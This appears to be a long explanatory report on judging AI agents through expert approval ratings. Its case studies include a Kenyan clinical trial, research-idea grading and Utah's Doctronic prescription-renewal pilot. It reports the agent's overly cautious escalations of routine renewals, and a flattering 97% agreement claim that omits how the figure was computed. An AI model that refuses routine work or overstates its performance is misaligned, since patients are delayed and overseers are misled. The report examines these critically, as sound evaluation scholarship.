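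The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, however, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

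The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figure establishes a benefit or a harm. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more.

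In a primary care trial of an AI clinical support tool, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes. But the trial found no significant difference in how often feverish patients received correct antibiotic treatment (42% with the tool and 46% without), although that comparison included only 315 patients. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, puts the improvement in its headline and the lack of a significant change in patient outcomes in the text.

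The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable effect for a tool whose advice the officers could ignore. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, but the officers had followed only 20% fully and another 57% partly. Agweyu and colleagues report that a study of rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

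Some benefits would also appear too late for a 14-day trial to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and says she would have missed its importance without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the defect might have caused no problems for months, and the trial would have recorded a success. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but it shows why finding no significant difference in outcomes doesn't make the better ratings worthless.

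Even the outcome in this trial depended partly on expert opinion. Two physicians judged whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure, which was defined to include inappropriate prescriptions. They did not know which group the patient was in, so their judgments were unlikely to favour the tool, but any blind spots they shared with other physicians would still affect the count.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

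When outcomes are hard to count, organisers can ask experts to judge a decision again after someone has carried it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) with research ideas about how to prompt language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, higher than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the results without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or the agent.

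| Mean score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. A developer who published only the first ratings could truthfully have said that experts expected the agent's ideas to work better. In the final ratings, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger than the evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse.

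The first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and some said their score assumed it would. They also rarely commented on weak comparisons or heavy computing requirements, which became obvious once there was a paper to read. Some of the AI proposals were impressive partly because they were unrealistic. Six included evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones, and one relied on a dataset that did not exist. But excluding the six ideas whose evaluations were replaced barely changed the results.

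The first ratings also did little to identify which ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between an idea's scores before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, these correlations are very imprecise, and disagreement among reviewers would have lowered them even if the first ratings were informative. A current model might also propose better ideas. But experts grading any untested plan have the same difficulty as the first reviewers, and an agent that writes attractive plans can benefit from it.

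The second reviewers knew the results, so their ratings are good evidence of whether an idea worked. The ratings would be poor evidence of whether trying the idea was reasonable at the time, because of outcome bias.

### Panels that predicted how patients would do

The best evidence that expert ratings can predict outcomes comes from heart medicine. Researchers have long asked panels to rate when a procedure is appropriate, using the nine-point RAND/UCLA method that Wu and colleagues later adapted for their harm scale. The panels rate types of cases rather than individual patients, so their members can't know how any patient fared.

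Hemingway and colleagues tested such ratings in a study published in 2001. According to *Coronary Revascularization Procedures Underused in the UK*, a news report on the study, nine experts rated bypass surgery and angioplasty (widening a blocked artery with a balloon), and the researchers followed 2,552 patients from three London hospitals for a median of 30 months. Bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 of them according to the ratings, but 26% of these received only medical treatment. At any given time, those patients were about four times as likely to die or have a heart attack as those who had the surgery. Outcomes were also related to the ratings across the whole scale, which suggests that the ratings contained more information than a simple yes or no.

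The fourfold difference probably exaggerates the benefit of following the panel. Nobody assigned the treatments at random, and doctors may have avoided operating on patients too frail to survive surgery, who would have done worse anyway. The researchers could adjust for differences recorded in patients' files, but not for everything a surgeon notices at the bedside.

Later studies found a similar pattern. In one, reported by Cardiovascular Business, patients whom the criteria classified as appropriate candidates had better results after three years if they received a procedure. In another, described in Health Imaging's *AIM*, two panels separately rated when patients with chest pain should have angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Among 9,356 patients, appropriate candidates who did not have angiography had more heart attacks and similar events. The two panels agreed only moderately,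 and the share of appropriate candidates who did not have angiography was 57% by one panel's ratings and 71% by the other's. So ratings can predict outcomes on average even when another panel would classify many patients differently.

Organisers can use this design with an AI agent if staff sometimes overrule it. For both highly rated and low-rated recommendations, they can compare what happens when staff follow the agent and when they don't. If the panel's ratings are valid, following the agent should help more when its recommendations are highly rated. Because staff have reasons for overruling an agent, the comparison will be more convincing if the organisers can randomly decide who receives its advice.

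### When expert judgment deserves confidence

These heart panels worked in a field where doctors had treated many similar patients and could draw on clinical trials. Other panels have less experience and evidence to draw on. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions under which an expert's judgment is likely to be good. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. They agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree.

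The first condition is a regular environment, with reliable signs of what will happen next. There are usually some signs that a burning building is about to collapse. An investor has much less evidence of where a share price will go, because other investors have already acted on the public information. The second condition is a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one study could recognise infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how.

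Experience without good feedback can make people more confident but no more accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert can be skilled at one task and poor at another. An auditor may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company but bad at detecting fraud. A panel's grades may therefore be trustworthy on one criterion but not another. An intensive care physician, for example, sees within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, but may never learn how that patient was doing a year later. Asking experts how sure they are won't show which grades to rely on, since Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be a poor guide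 to accuracy.

Organisers can ask whether panel members routinely learn how decisions like these turn out, and how soon. Without that feedback, organisers should give the ratings less weight and put more effort into planting cases with known answers or following up on outcomes. Feedback matters less when the experts can calculate the answer or look it up, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgment.

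Grading an AI agent may also be new even to experts with decades of experience. Supervisors learn to spot a confused trainee from hesitant or disorganised notes, but a fluent agent gives fewer such signs. Planted cases can provide some of the missing feedback if the organisers give experts the answers to a practice set before the real grading begins.

### Sound decisions that look wrong

A panel can underrate an agent whose good decisions are unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein note that chess champions such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own. They could recognise that the champion was right once someone explained the idea, but a panel that saw only the move might have marked it as a mistake.

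Experts can also be wrong to reject a decision that looks too simple. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared clinicians' judgments with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and there was little difference in the other 65. Formulas have an advantage when the available signs are weak, because they apply the same weights every time. An expert might object, perhaps correctly, that the formula ignored a striking detail in one of those cases, but people who adjust for such details do worse overall.

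Suppose the experts on the invented panel approve 95% of conventional good decisions and 50% of bad ones. One agent makes only conventional decisions, and 85% of them are good. Another agent makes good decisions 95% of the time, but a fifth of its good decisions are unfamiliar, and the experts approve only 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Conventional agent | Unconventional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 85% | 95% |
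| Approval rate | 88% | 86% |
| Good decisions estimated by the formula | 85% | 80% |

The better agent gets the lower approval rate, and the correction formula widens the gap. The formula fails because the organisers measured the true approval rate on conventional planted decisions, and that rate is too high for an agent that often makes unfamiliar decisions.

Developers could use this possibility to excuse any low score, so they should have to support it with evidence. In a regular environment where experts get good feedback, an expert's rejection is a strong sign that the decision was bad. Kahneman and Klein report that studies of simple formulas had found no clear cases of clinicians missing a highly reliable sign that the formula used. A modern agent can use far more information than those formulas did, so it may find signs that clinicians have missed. But its developer should be able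 to show that using those signs improves results.

Organisers can start with the decisions that the panel rejected, either asking the agent to explain them or, more safely, testing them directly. An explanation may change an expert's mind for the right reason, but it can also persuade experts to approve a bad decision. In air traffic control, organisers could run the agent's solution and the experts' preferred one through the same simulated traffic many times, with delayed replies and failed radios, and count how often aircraft come too close to each other.

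## Calculating what an approval rate supports

An approval rate depends partly on which cases the organisers happen to draw. With a different 200 cases, the invented panel might have approved 90% or 94% of the same agent's decisions instead of 92%. A margin of error shows how large such differences are likely to be, but it is easy to calculate one that is too small.

### Counting decisions as well as ratings

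If every rating were independent, the 95% margin of error for an approval rate p based on n ratings would be:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 92% and 1,000 ratings, that is 1.7 points either way. (Ranges calculated like this contain the true rate about 95% of the time.)

The invented panel's ratings are not independent, because five experts graded each decision. When the agent makes a bad decision, several of them are likely to reject it, so a sample with a few extra bad decisions will have many extra rejections. The design effect measures how much this matters:

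1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of ratings per decision and r is the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same decision. With five experts and the correlation of 0.32 calculated earlier, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.32 = 2.28. The 1,000 ratings therefore contain about as much information as 439 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 2.28). The margin grows by a factor of √2.28, from 1.7 points to 2.5, so the range is 89.5% to 94.5%.

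Organisers can get the same margin without knowing the correlation. They calculate the share of experts who approved each decision, then treat those 200 shares as their data instead of the 1,000 ratings.

The design effect also shows what a larger budget would buy:

| Panel | Ratings | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts, 200 decisions | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 10 experts, 200 decisions | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
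| 5 experts, 400 decisions | 2,000 | 1.8 points |
| 1 expert per decision, 1,000 decisions | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

Doubling the number of experts hardly helps, while doubling the number of decisions helps a lot.

The 2.5-point margin accounts for the choice of cases but not the choice of experts. Suppose the five experts' own approval rates were 86%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 97%. The average is still 92%, but five other experts could easily have had a different average. A claim about what experts in general would approve would need a margin of more than 4 points.

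The margin also doesn't account for experts' mistakes. Applying the earlier correction formula widens it from 2.5 points to about 6 for experts who graded without seeing the agent's reasons and to about 16 for experts who read them. Uncertainty in the true and false approval rates would widen it further.

### When the panel finds no harmful decisions

The usual formula for the margin of error fails when the observed rate is zero. The invented panel rated none of the 200 cases "harmful", so the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that 200 cases can prove the agent never does harm.

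If an agent makes n decisions and none is harmful, we can use the rule of three to be 95% confident that its rate of harmful decisions is below about 3 ÷ n. The rule works because an agent whose decisions are harmful at rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no harmful ones in n decisions, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For 200 decisions, the limit is 1.5%. An agent with that rate would make about 150 harmful decisions in 10,000 cases.

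Putting the number of ratings into the rule gives 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%, which is far too low, because five experts reading the same 200 decisions can't find harm in cases the agent never saw.

Extra experts do make it more likely that somebody will notice a harmful decision. If the panel notices only half of harmful decisions, the limit doubles to 3%, because the 200 decisions then provide only as much evidence as 100 would if the panel noticed every harmful one. Five experts who each noticed half independently would together miss only about 3% of harmful decisions. But experts who trained together or read the same misleading reasons will often miss the same ones. The organisers can estimate the panel's detection rate by planting harmful decisions in the sample and counting how many of them at least one expert calls harmful.

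The number of cases needed rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

| Harm rate to rule out | Cases if the panel notices every harmful decision | Cases if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

These numbers apply only if the panel finds no harmful decisions. If it finds one, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. Even a fairly safe agent, with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, or half the limit, will usually fail the test, because it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a harmful decision.

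At five minutes per rating, five experts would need a total of 1,250 hours to grade 3,000 cases and 12,500 hours to grade 30,000, which few organisers could manage. Organisers can grade fewer cases if they know which situations could lead to serious harm. Suppose that an agent can do serious harm only in a situation that arises once in 50 cases. If the panel grades 300 of those cases and notices no harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm is 1% within that group and 1 in 5,000 overall. This saves the panel from grading thousands of cases, but the overall limit depends on the organisers being right that the other 49 cases in 50 are safe.

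### Comparing two versions of an agent

When developers want to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one, the panel should grade both on the same cases. In this example, a decision counts as approved if most of the experts approve it.

| | New version approved | New version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approved | 182 | 2 |
| Old version rejected | 10 | 6 |

The panel approves 184 of the old version's 200 decisions (92%) and 192 of the new version's (96%). Both versions decided the same cases and got the same verdict on 188 of them, so only the other 12 help show which is better. The panel approved only the new version's decision in ten of those and only the old version's in two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If the versions had been tested on separate sets of cases, the same 4-point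 difference would have a margin of error of 4.6 points and could easily be chance.

The approval rates alone don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. If the new version had done better in 16 cases and the old one in eight, the rates would still have been 92% and 96%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. A developer who reports that an update raised approval from 92% to 96% should therefore report those counts too.

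Paired comparison can also save the experts' time. Where the two versions make the same decision, one grade will do for both.

### Utah's prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah shows how these calculations apply to published figures. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI agent made by Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. The agent either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a physician. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

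In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives these results:

| The agent's decision | Share of cases | Physicians who agreed | What disagreement meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72% | 91% | The physician wanted more information, such as a lab result |
| Escalate | 28% | 69% | The physician thought the escalation too cautious |

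Overall, physicians agreed with the agent at first review in 0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69% = 85% of cases. More than half of the disagreements were about excessive caution, which delays patients but is unlikely to harm them if a physician sees them soon. The 91% agreement on renewals is more useful than the 85% for deciding whether the agent can work alone, because a mistaken renewal would go straight to the pharmacy without review.

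The data sheet also gives a higher figure. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the request, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. A second opinion is a reasonable way to check whether the first physician was too strict, but the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

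We can estimate what a second review of every renewal would have shown. Of every 100 renewals, the first physician questioned 9, and the second sided with the agent in about 6 of those. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the second would also have questioned about 6 of the 91 that the first approved. They would then have both approved about 85%, both questioned 3%, and split on the remaining 12%. The same reviews could therefore produce an approval rate of 97% if one approval is enough, or 85% if a renewal needs two.

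Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors. If this is the figure from the data sheet, the claim omits that a renewal needed approval from only one of two physicians and that the agent's escalations don't count.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, makes a different comparison and reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. That fits the estimate above, in which two physicians agree on 88% of renewals. But this is a low standard, because the agent has by definition approved every case it recommends for renewal, and any system that approves every case will agree 91% of the time with a physician who approves 91% of them. The comparison doesn't show that the agent can identify the renewals that need another look.

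### Who reviewed the renewals, and how many

In the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the agent had not asked about. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials don't show that the system has access to a patient's lab results or physician notes. When the state's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the pilot with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary renewals are imperfect too, and if the same reviewers would also question 9% of a colleague's renewals, the agent's 91% would look much better.

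Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't say how many cases it included. With 250 recommended renewals, the margin on the 91% would be about 3.5 points, and with 600 it would be 2.3. The real margin is probably wider, because Doctronic says many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Renewals for the same patient are alike, as ratings of the same decision are, so they need a design effect too.

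None of the three agreement figures reaches the 98% that the state requires before it loosens review. Even a score of exactly 98% would be weak evidence in a small sample, since 245 agreements in 250 cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 95.4%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 98%, the state would need a sample of 250 cases to contain no more than one disagreement.

The numbers are also small for any one kind of drug. According to Deseret News (2026), the agent must complete at least 250 refills in each of nine drug classes before it leaves the first phase, though *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and Healthesystems describe the requirement as 250 patients in total. If physicians saw no harmful renewals among 250 in one class, the rate of harmful renewals in that class could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. Even the larger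 requirement, 2,250 refills, averages only about 12 for each drug on the list. If physicians saw no harm in 12 renewals of a drug, the rate for that drug could still be as high as 22%.

The severity of the disagreements is more encouraging. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported after about three months that Doctronic had rated each disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so the lack of incidents reflects their work as well as the agent's. An outside team that tried to misuse the system also found possible vulnerabilities, which a review of ordinary patients' requests would be unlikely to reveal.

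### The objections and the state's reply

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. They argued that every refill requires someone to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this, they said, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that some members had already objected that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient.

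The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had vetted the pilot, that the agent asks about side effects and interactions, and that it can't start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. They argued mainly that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the results.

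This is a fair answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens once physicians stop reviewing each renewal first. The American College of Physicians (2026) addressed that concern in June, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that an agent is safe to use independently. It warned that reviewers may trust a computer's recommendation too much, and asked for independent evidence on whether the agent misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

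The college's argument is sound. The college also cited the renewals that reviewers had questioned as a reason to keep physicians involved. That reason is weaker, because a second physician agreed with the agent on most of them. Both physicians still questioned about 3% of renewals, which would be 3,000 a year in a service that handles 100,000.

Better evidence before the launch would have helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the only publication about the technology was a study by company scientists, in which its diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 online consultations. Diagnosing a new problem is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable, so that figure is weak evidence for or against the technology's ability to handle renewals.

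### Where the pilot stands

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, although in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Under the state's plan, physicians in the second phase review renewals shortly after the agent issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase differently, as a check of 10% of cases.)

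The independent review is under way but had produced few public results by November. Nonalgorithmic, citing documents obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are checking the company's figures. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the agent completed fewer than 600, about a quarter at most. It had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The 72% figure may exclude requests that patients abandoned or that failed an eligibility check, but anyone quoting either percentage should explain what happened to the remaining requests.

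In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the agent over a safety concern. If the agent completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals, which number fewer than 600. They would be 3% of about 430 renewals, so they may be the cases that the 97% figure leaves out. The company reports no adverse events, but even if patients reported every one, finding none in 600 renewals would still be compatible with an adverse event rate of 0.5%.

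Utah has changed its approach for newer pilots and is bringing in outside evaluators, Stevens (2026) reported in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One of the new agents, made by Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, and that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. If nobody finds a harmful prescription among those 500, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still be 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable when the likely harm is dry skin, but it would not be for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

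Utah may also tighten its definition of meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, posted by the state on November 24, that would require a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time or information would not count. The later phases of the Doctronic pilot would not meet this standard, so such a system could operate only under a special agreement with the state, as Doctronic's does now.

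### When an approval rate expires

An approval rate describes one version of an agent, using certain tools on a certain mix of cases. It may no longer hold once any of these changes.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many escalations too cautious. If tuning turned exactly those escalations into renewals, the agent would recommend renewal in 81% of cases, and physicians would agree with about 92% of those recommendations. If it turned the same number of escalations, chosen at random, into renewals, physicians would agree with only about 85%. The company can't predict from the original 91% which result it would get, so it would have to measure agreement again.

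Changing an agent's tools can matter as much as changing its model. Doctronic's agent checks prescriptions against a national pharmacy database, and would make different decisions if that database were updated more slowly. Access to lab results would probably improve its decisions, but the old approval rate would still describe the agent without them.

The mix of cases can also change after the test. In the earlier example of routine and difficult cases, the approval rate would fall from 92% to 86% if the share of difficult cases rose from one in ten to three in ten. Doctronic's mix of cases is likely to keep changing, because the company hopes to add new medicines and expand to other states, and Utah has dropped two drugs from the list. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns in TechTarget's article that a vendor may be able to change an AI tool significantly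 after an organisation has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

A published approval rate should come with the agent's version, its tools, the dates of the test and a description of the cases. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record some of this, including the version of each AI tool they run and the patients they use it on.

After an update, the organisers don't always have to repeat the whole study. They can run the new version on the old 200 cases and ask experts to grade only the decisions that changed. If five changed, the approval rate on those cases can't have moved by more than 2.5 percentage points. They should also add some new cases, because the developer may have used the panel's comments on the old ones to improve the agent.

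Random checks can catch changes that nobody announced, but they work slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 92% to 88%, the organisers would need about 400 newly graded decisions, which would take four months at 100 a month. Rare harm takes longer to find. If an update caused one harmful renewal in every 500 and the agent issued 1,000 renewals a month, patients would receive about two harmful renewals each month, but a 10% sample would have only about an 18% chance of including one. Checking far more decisions than usual just after an update therefore makes sense.

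## Judging what approval shows about trust

An approval rate does not show how much the experts trust the agent, even if the rate is up to date and its margin of error is accurate. An expert who approves a drug dose may think only that this dose is right. She may also believe that the agent is good at choosing doses, or be willing to let it choose the next one without her. Or she may have approved so many doses that morning that she has stopped reading them closely.

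| What an approval may express | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with one decision | The expert decides the case before seeing the agent's decision, and the organisers compare the two |
| Belief that the agent is competent | A questionnaire after the expert has seen the agent handle several cases |
| Willingness to delegate | A choice of who should decide the next case, ideally with something at stake |
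| Habit | Planted bad decisions, and whether the expert catches fewer of them as the session goes on |

A panel that collects only grades can't separate approval based on trust in the agent's judgment from approval based on agreement with its choice. Having experts record their own decisions first can help. Suppose an expert writes down her decision in each of 200 cases before seeing the agent's. The agent makes the same choice in 150 cases, and she approves 148 of those. It chooses differently in the other 50, and she approves 36. Her overall approval rate is 92%, but most of her approvals are for choices she had already made herself. Her 72% approval rate in the other 50 cases is better evidence of whether she would accept the agent's judgment in place of her own.

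### Relying on the agent when it is right

Trust is well placed if people rely on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Measuring this requires two rates: how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. These rates resemble the true and false approval rates, but they measure what people do rather than how people grade the agent's decisions.

Suppose an agent gives yes-or-no advice and is right 80% of the time. One nurse always follows it, so 80% of her decisions are right. Another follows 90% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. She follows only 76% of its advice overall, but 88% of her decisions are right. A study that measured only how often the nurses followed the agent would show more trust in the first nurse, but not that the second was using the agent better.

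Questionnaires have the same weakness. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, recruited 177 US security experts, most of them airport officers who used an AI system to check whether two photographs showed the same person. Half of the officers got a version with extra information, such as the system's confidence and the source of its training images. On one established trust questionnaire, they gave it a significantly higher average score than the other officers gave the plain version (4.62 against 4.18), but on a second questionnaire the difference was smaller and not significant. The officers with the extra information were right 77% of the time and the others 75%, which was not a significant difference either.

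Salehi and colleagues had the correct answers but did not test whether the officers' trust matched the system's performance. This test would have been useful because the algorithm was right only about 56% of the time on a set of difficult faces. They also warn that some practitioners treat a high trust score as proof that a system deserves trust, which most researchers in the field avoid doing.

Reliance can be hard to count, too. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) points out that clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it without adopting it. A study that records only "accepted" or "rejected" will misclassify both. In most studies, the clinician reviews a case and then looks at the AI's prediction, whereas a real system might interrupt with an alert at the bedside.

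### The In the Moment evaluation

DARPA's In the Moment program, which covers the battlefield triage dilemmas described earlier, set out to measure people's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust this way for the program and contrasts it with technical measures such as an error rate, which would require agreement on the right answers.

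McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present the results. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, about 70% of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first worked through an assessment of four priorities:

- how far to favour patients who were less to blame for the situation
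- how far to favour members of one's own unit
- how much weight to give one's own safety
- whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones

The researchers then showed each participant decisions by several AI deciders. They had set one to match the participant's priorities and another to differ from them. A baseline decider had no such setting. Participants rated how much they trusted each decider and chose which they would delegate to.

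Participants tended to trust a decider more when its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22 when the deciders varied on one priority and 0.23 when they varied on several. Similarity therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Yet when participants had to choose between the matched decider and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

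These results are compatible because people differ in how much they trust anyone. Suppose four medics rate their trust in the baseline at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each rates the matched decider half a point higher. All four would choose the matched decider, but the correlation between matching and trust across the eight ratings would be only 0.22. Asking each person to choose removes the differences between trusting and suspicious people, so a slight preference can produce a clear majority if most people share it.

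Medics had to pick one of the two deciders even if they trusted neither, so the 85% figure doesn't show how strong the preference was or that 85% of medics would hand over a real decision. A fuller measure of willingness to delegate would need a third option, in which the medic keeps the decision.

The evaluation does show that people prefer to delegate to something that decides as they would. A pilot study for the same program, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), supports this. In it, 263 civilians with no medical training saw an AI's triage decisions. When the AI made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, so the explanations seemed to reinforce trust rather than create it.

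The evaluation does not show that the matched deciders made better decisions, because McVay and colleagues report no measure of decision quality. The deciders also may not have been designed to choose the option with the best medical result. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one of the program's developers built its deciders. A language model scores how strongly each option reflects a given priority, and a formula then picks the option closest to the target profile.

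*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The baseline model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers tell the model to give weight to what patients deserve, it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit". A medic who also gives weight to what patients deserve might well delegate to the second version. But many people would call its decision worse, and among wounded soldiers the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who gets treated first.

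Still, where no independent standard makes one choice better, as may be true of some triage dilemmas, the person responsible for the decision might reasonably want an agent that shares their priorities. But this argument covers only the part of a decision that depends on values. An agent can share a medic's priorities exactly and still miss internal bleeding. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that someone deciding whether to delegate should weigh an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. It concludes that trusting an agent whatever the problem would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs.

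The evaluation also did not measure reliance on wrong outputs, since its dilemmas had no agreed answers. The organisers could add cases in which the matched decider makes a plain medical error, such as ignoring a blocked airway, and see whether medics still prefer it to a baseline that gets those cases right. According to Kitware, the program aims to raise the preference for matched deciders from 60% to 85%. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people tend to trust AI too much to begin with, including in grave decisions, and that in many situations a well-designed system should counter that tendency. If so, a higher delegation rate could make matters worse.

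A British trial in October 2025 used the same methods. Participants reviewed the responses of a "medic", decided whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Their answers therefore can't show how willing they would be to delegate to a medic they knew was an AI.

An ordinary expert panel could show the same effect as the medics. If experts favour agents that share their priorities, a developer can raise the approval rate by tuning the agent to the panel's priorities, without making its decisions better. Hospital doctors with different priorities might then approve far fewer of those decisions.

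### Liking the reasoning and adopting the answer

A study with three physicians shows that being willing to delegate to an agent is different from admiring how it reasons. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the physicians 315 cases, each with medical images and a known answer. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, handled each case twice, once with tools such as literature search and once without. GPT-4o, an older model, also answered. The physicians did not know which answers came from which setup.

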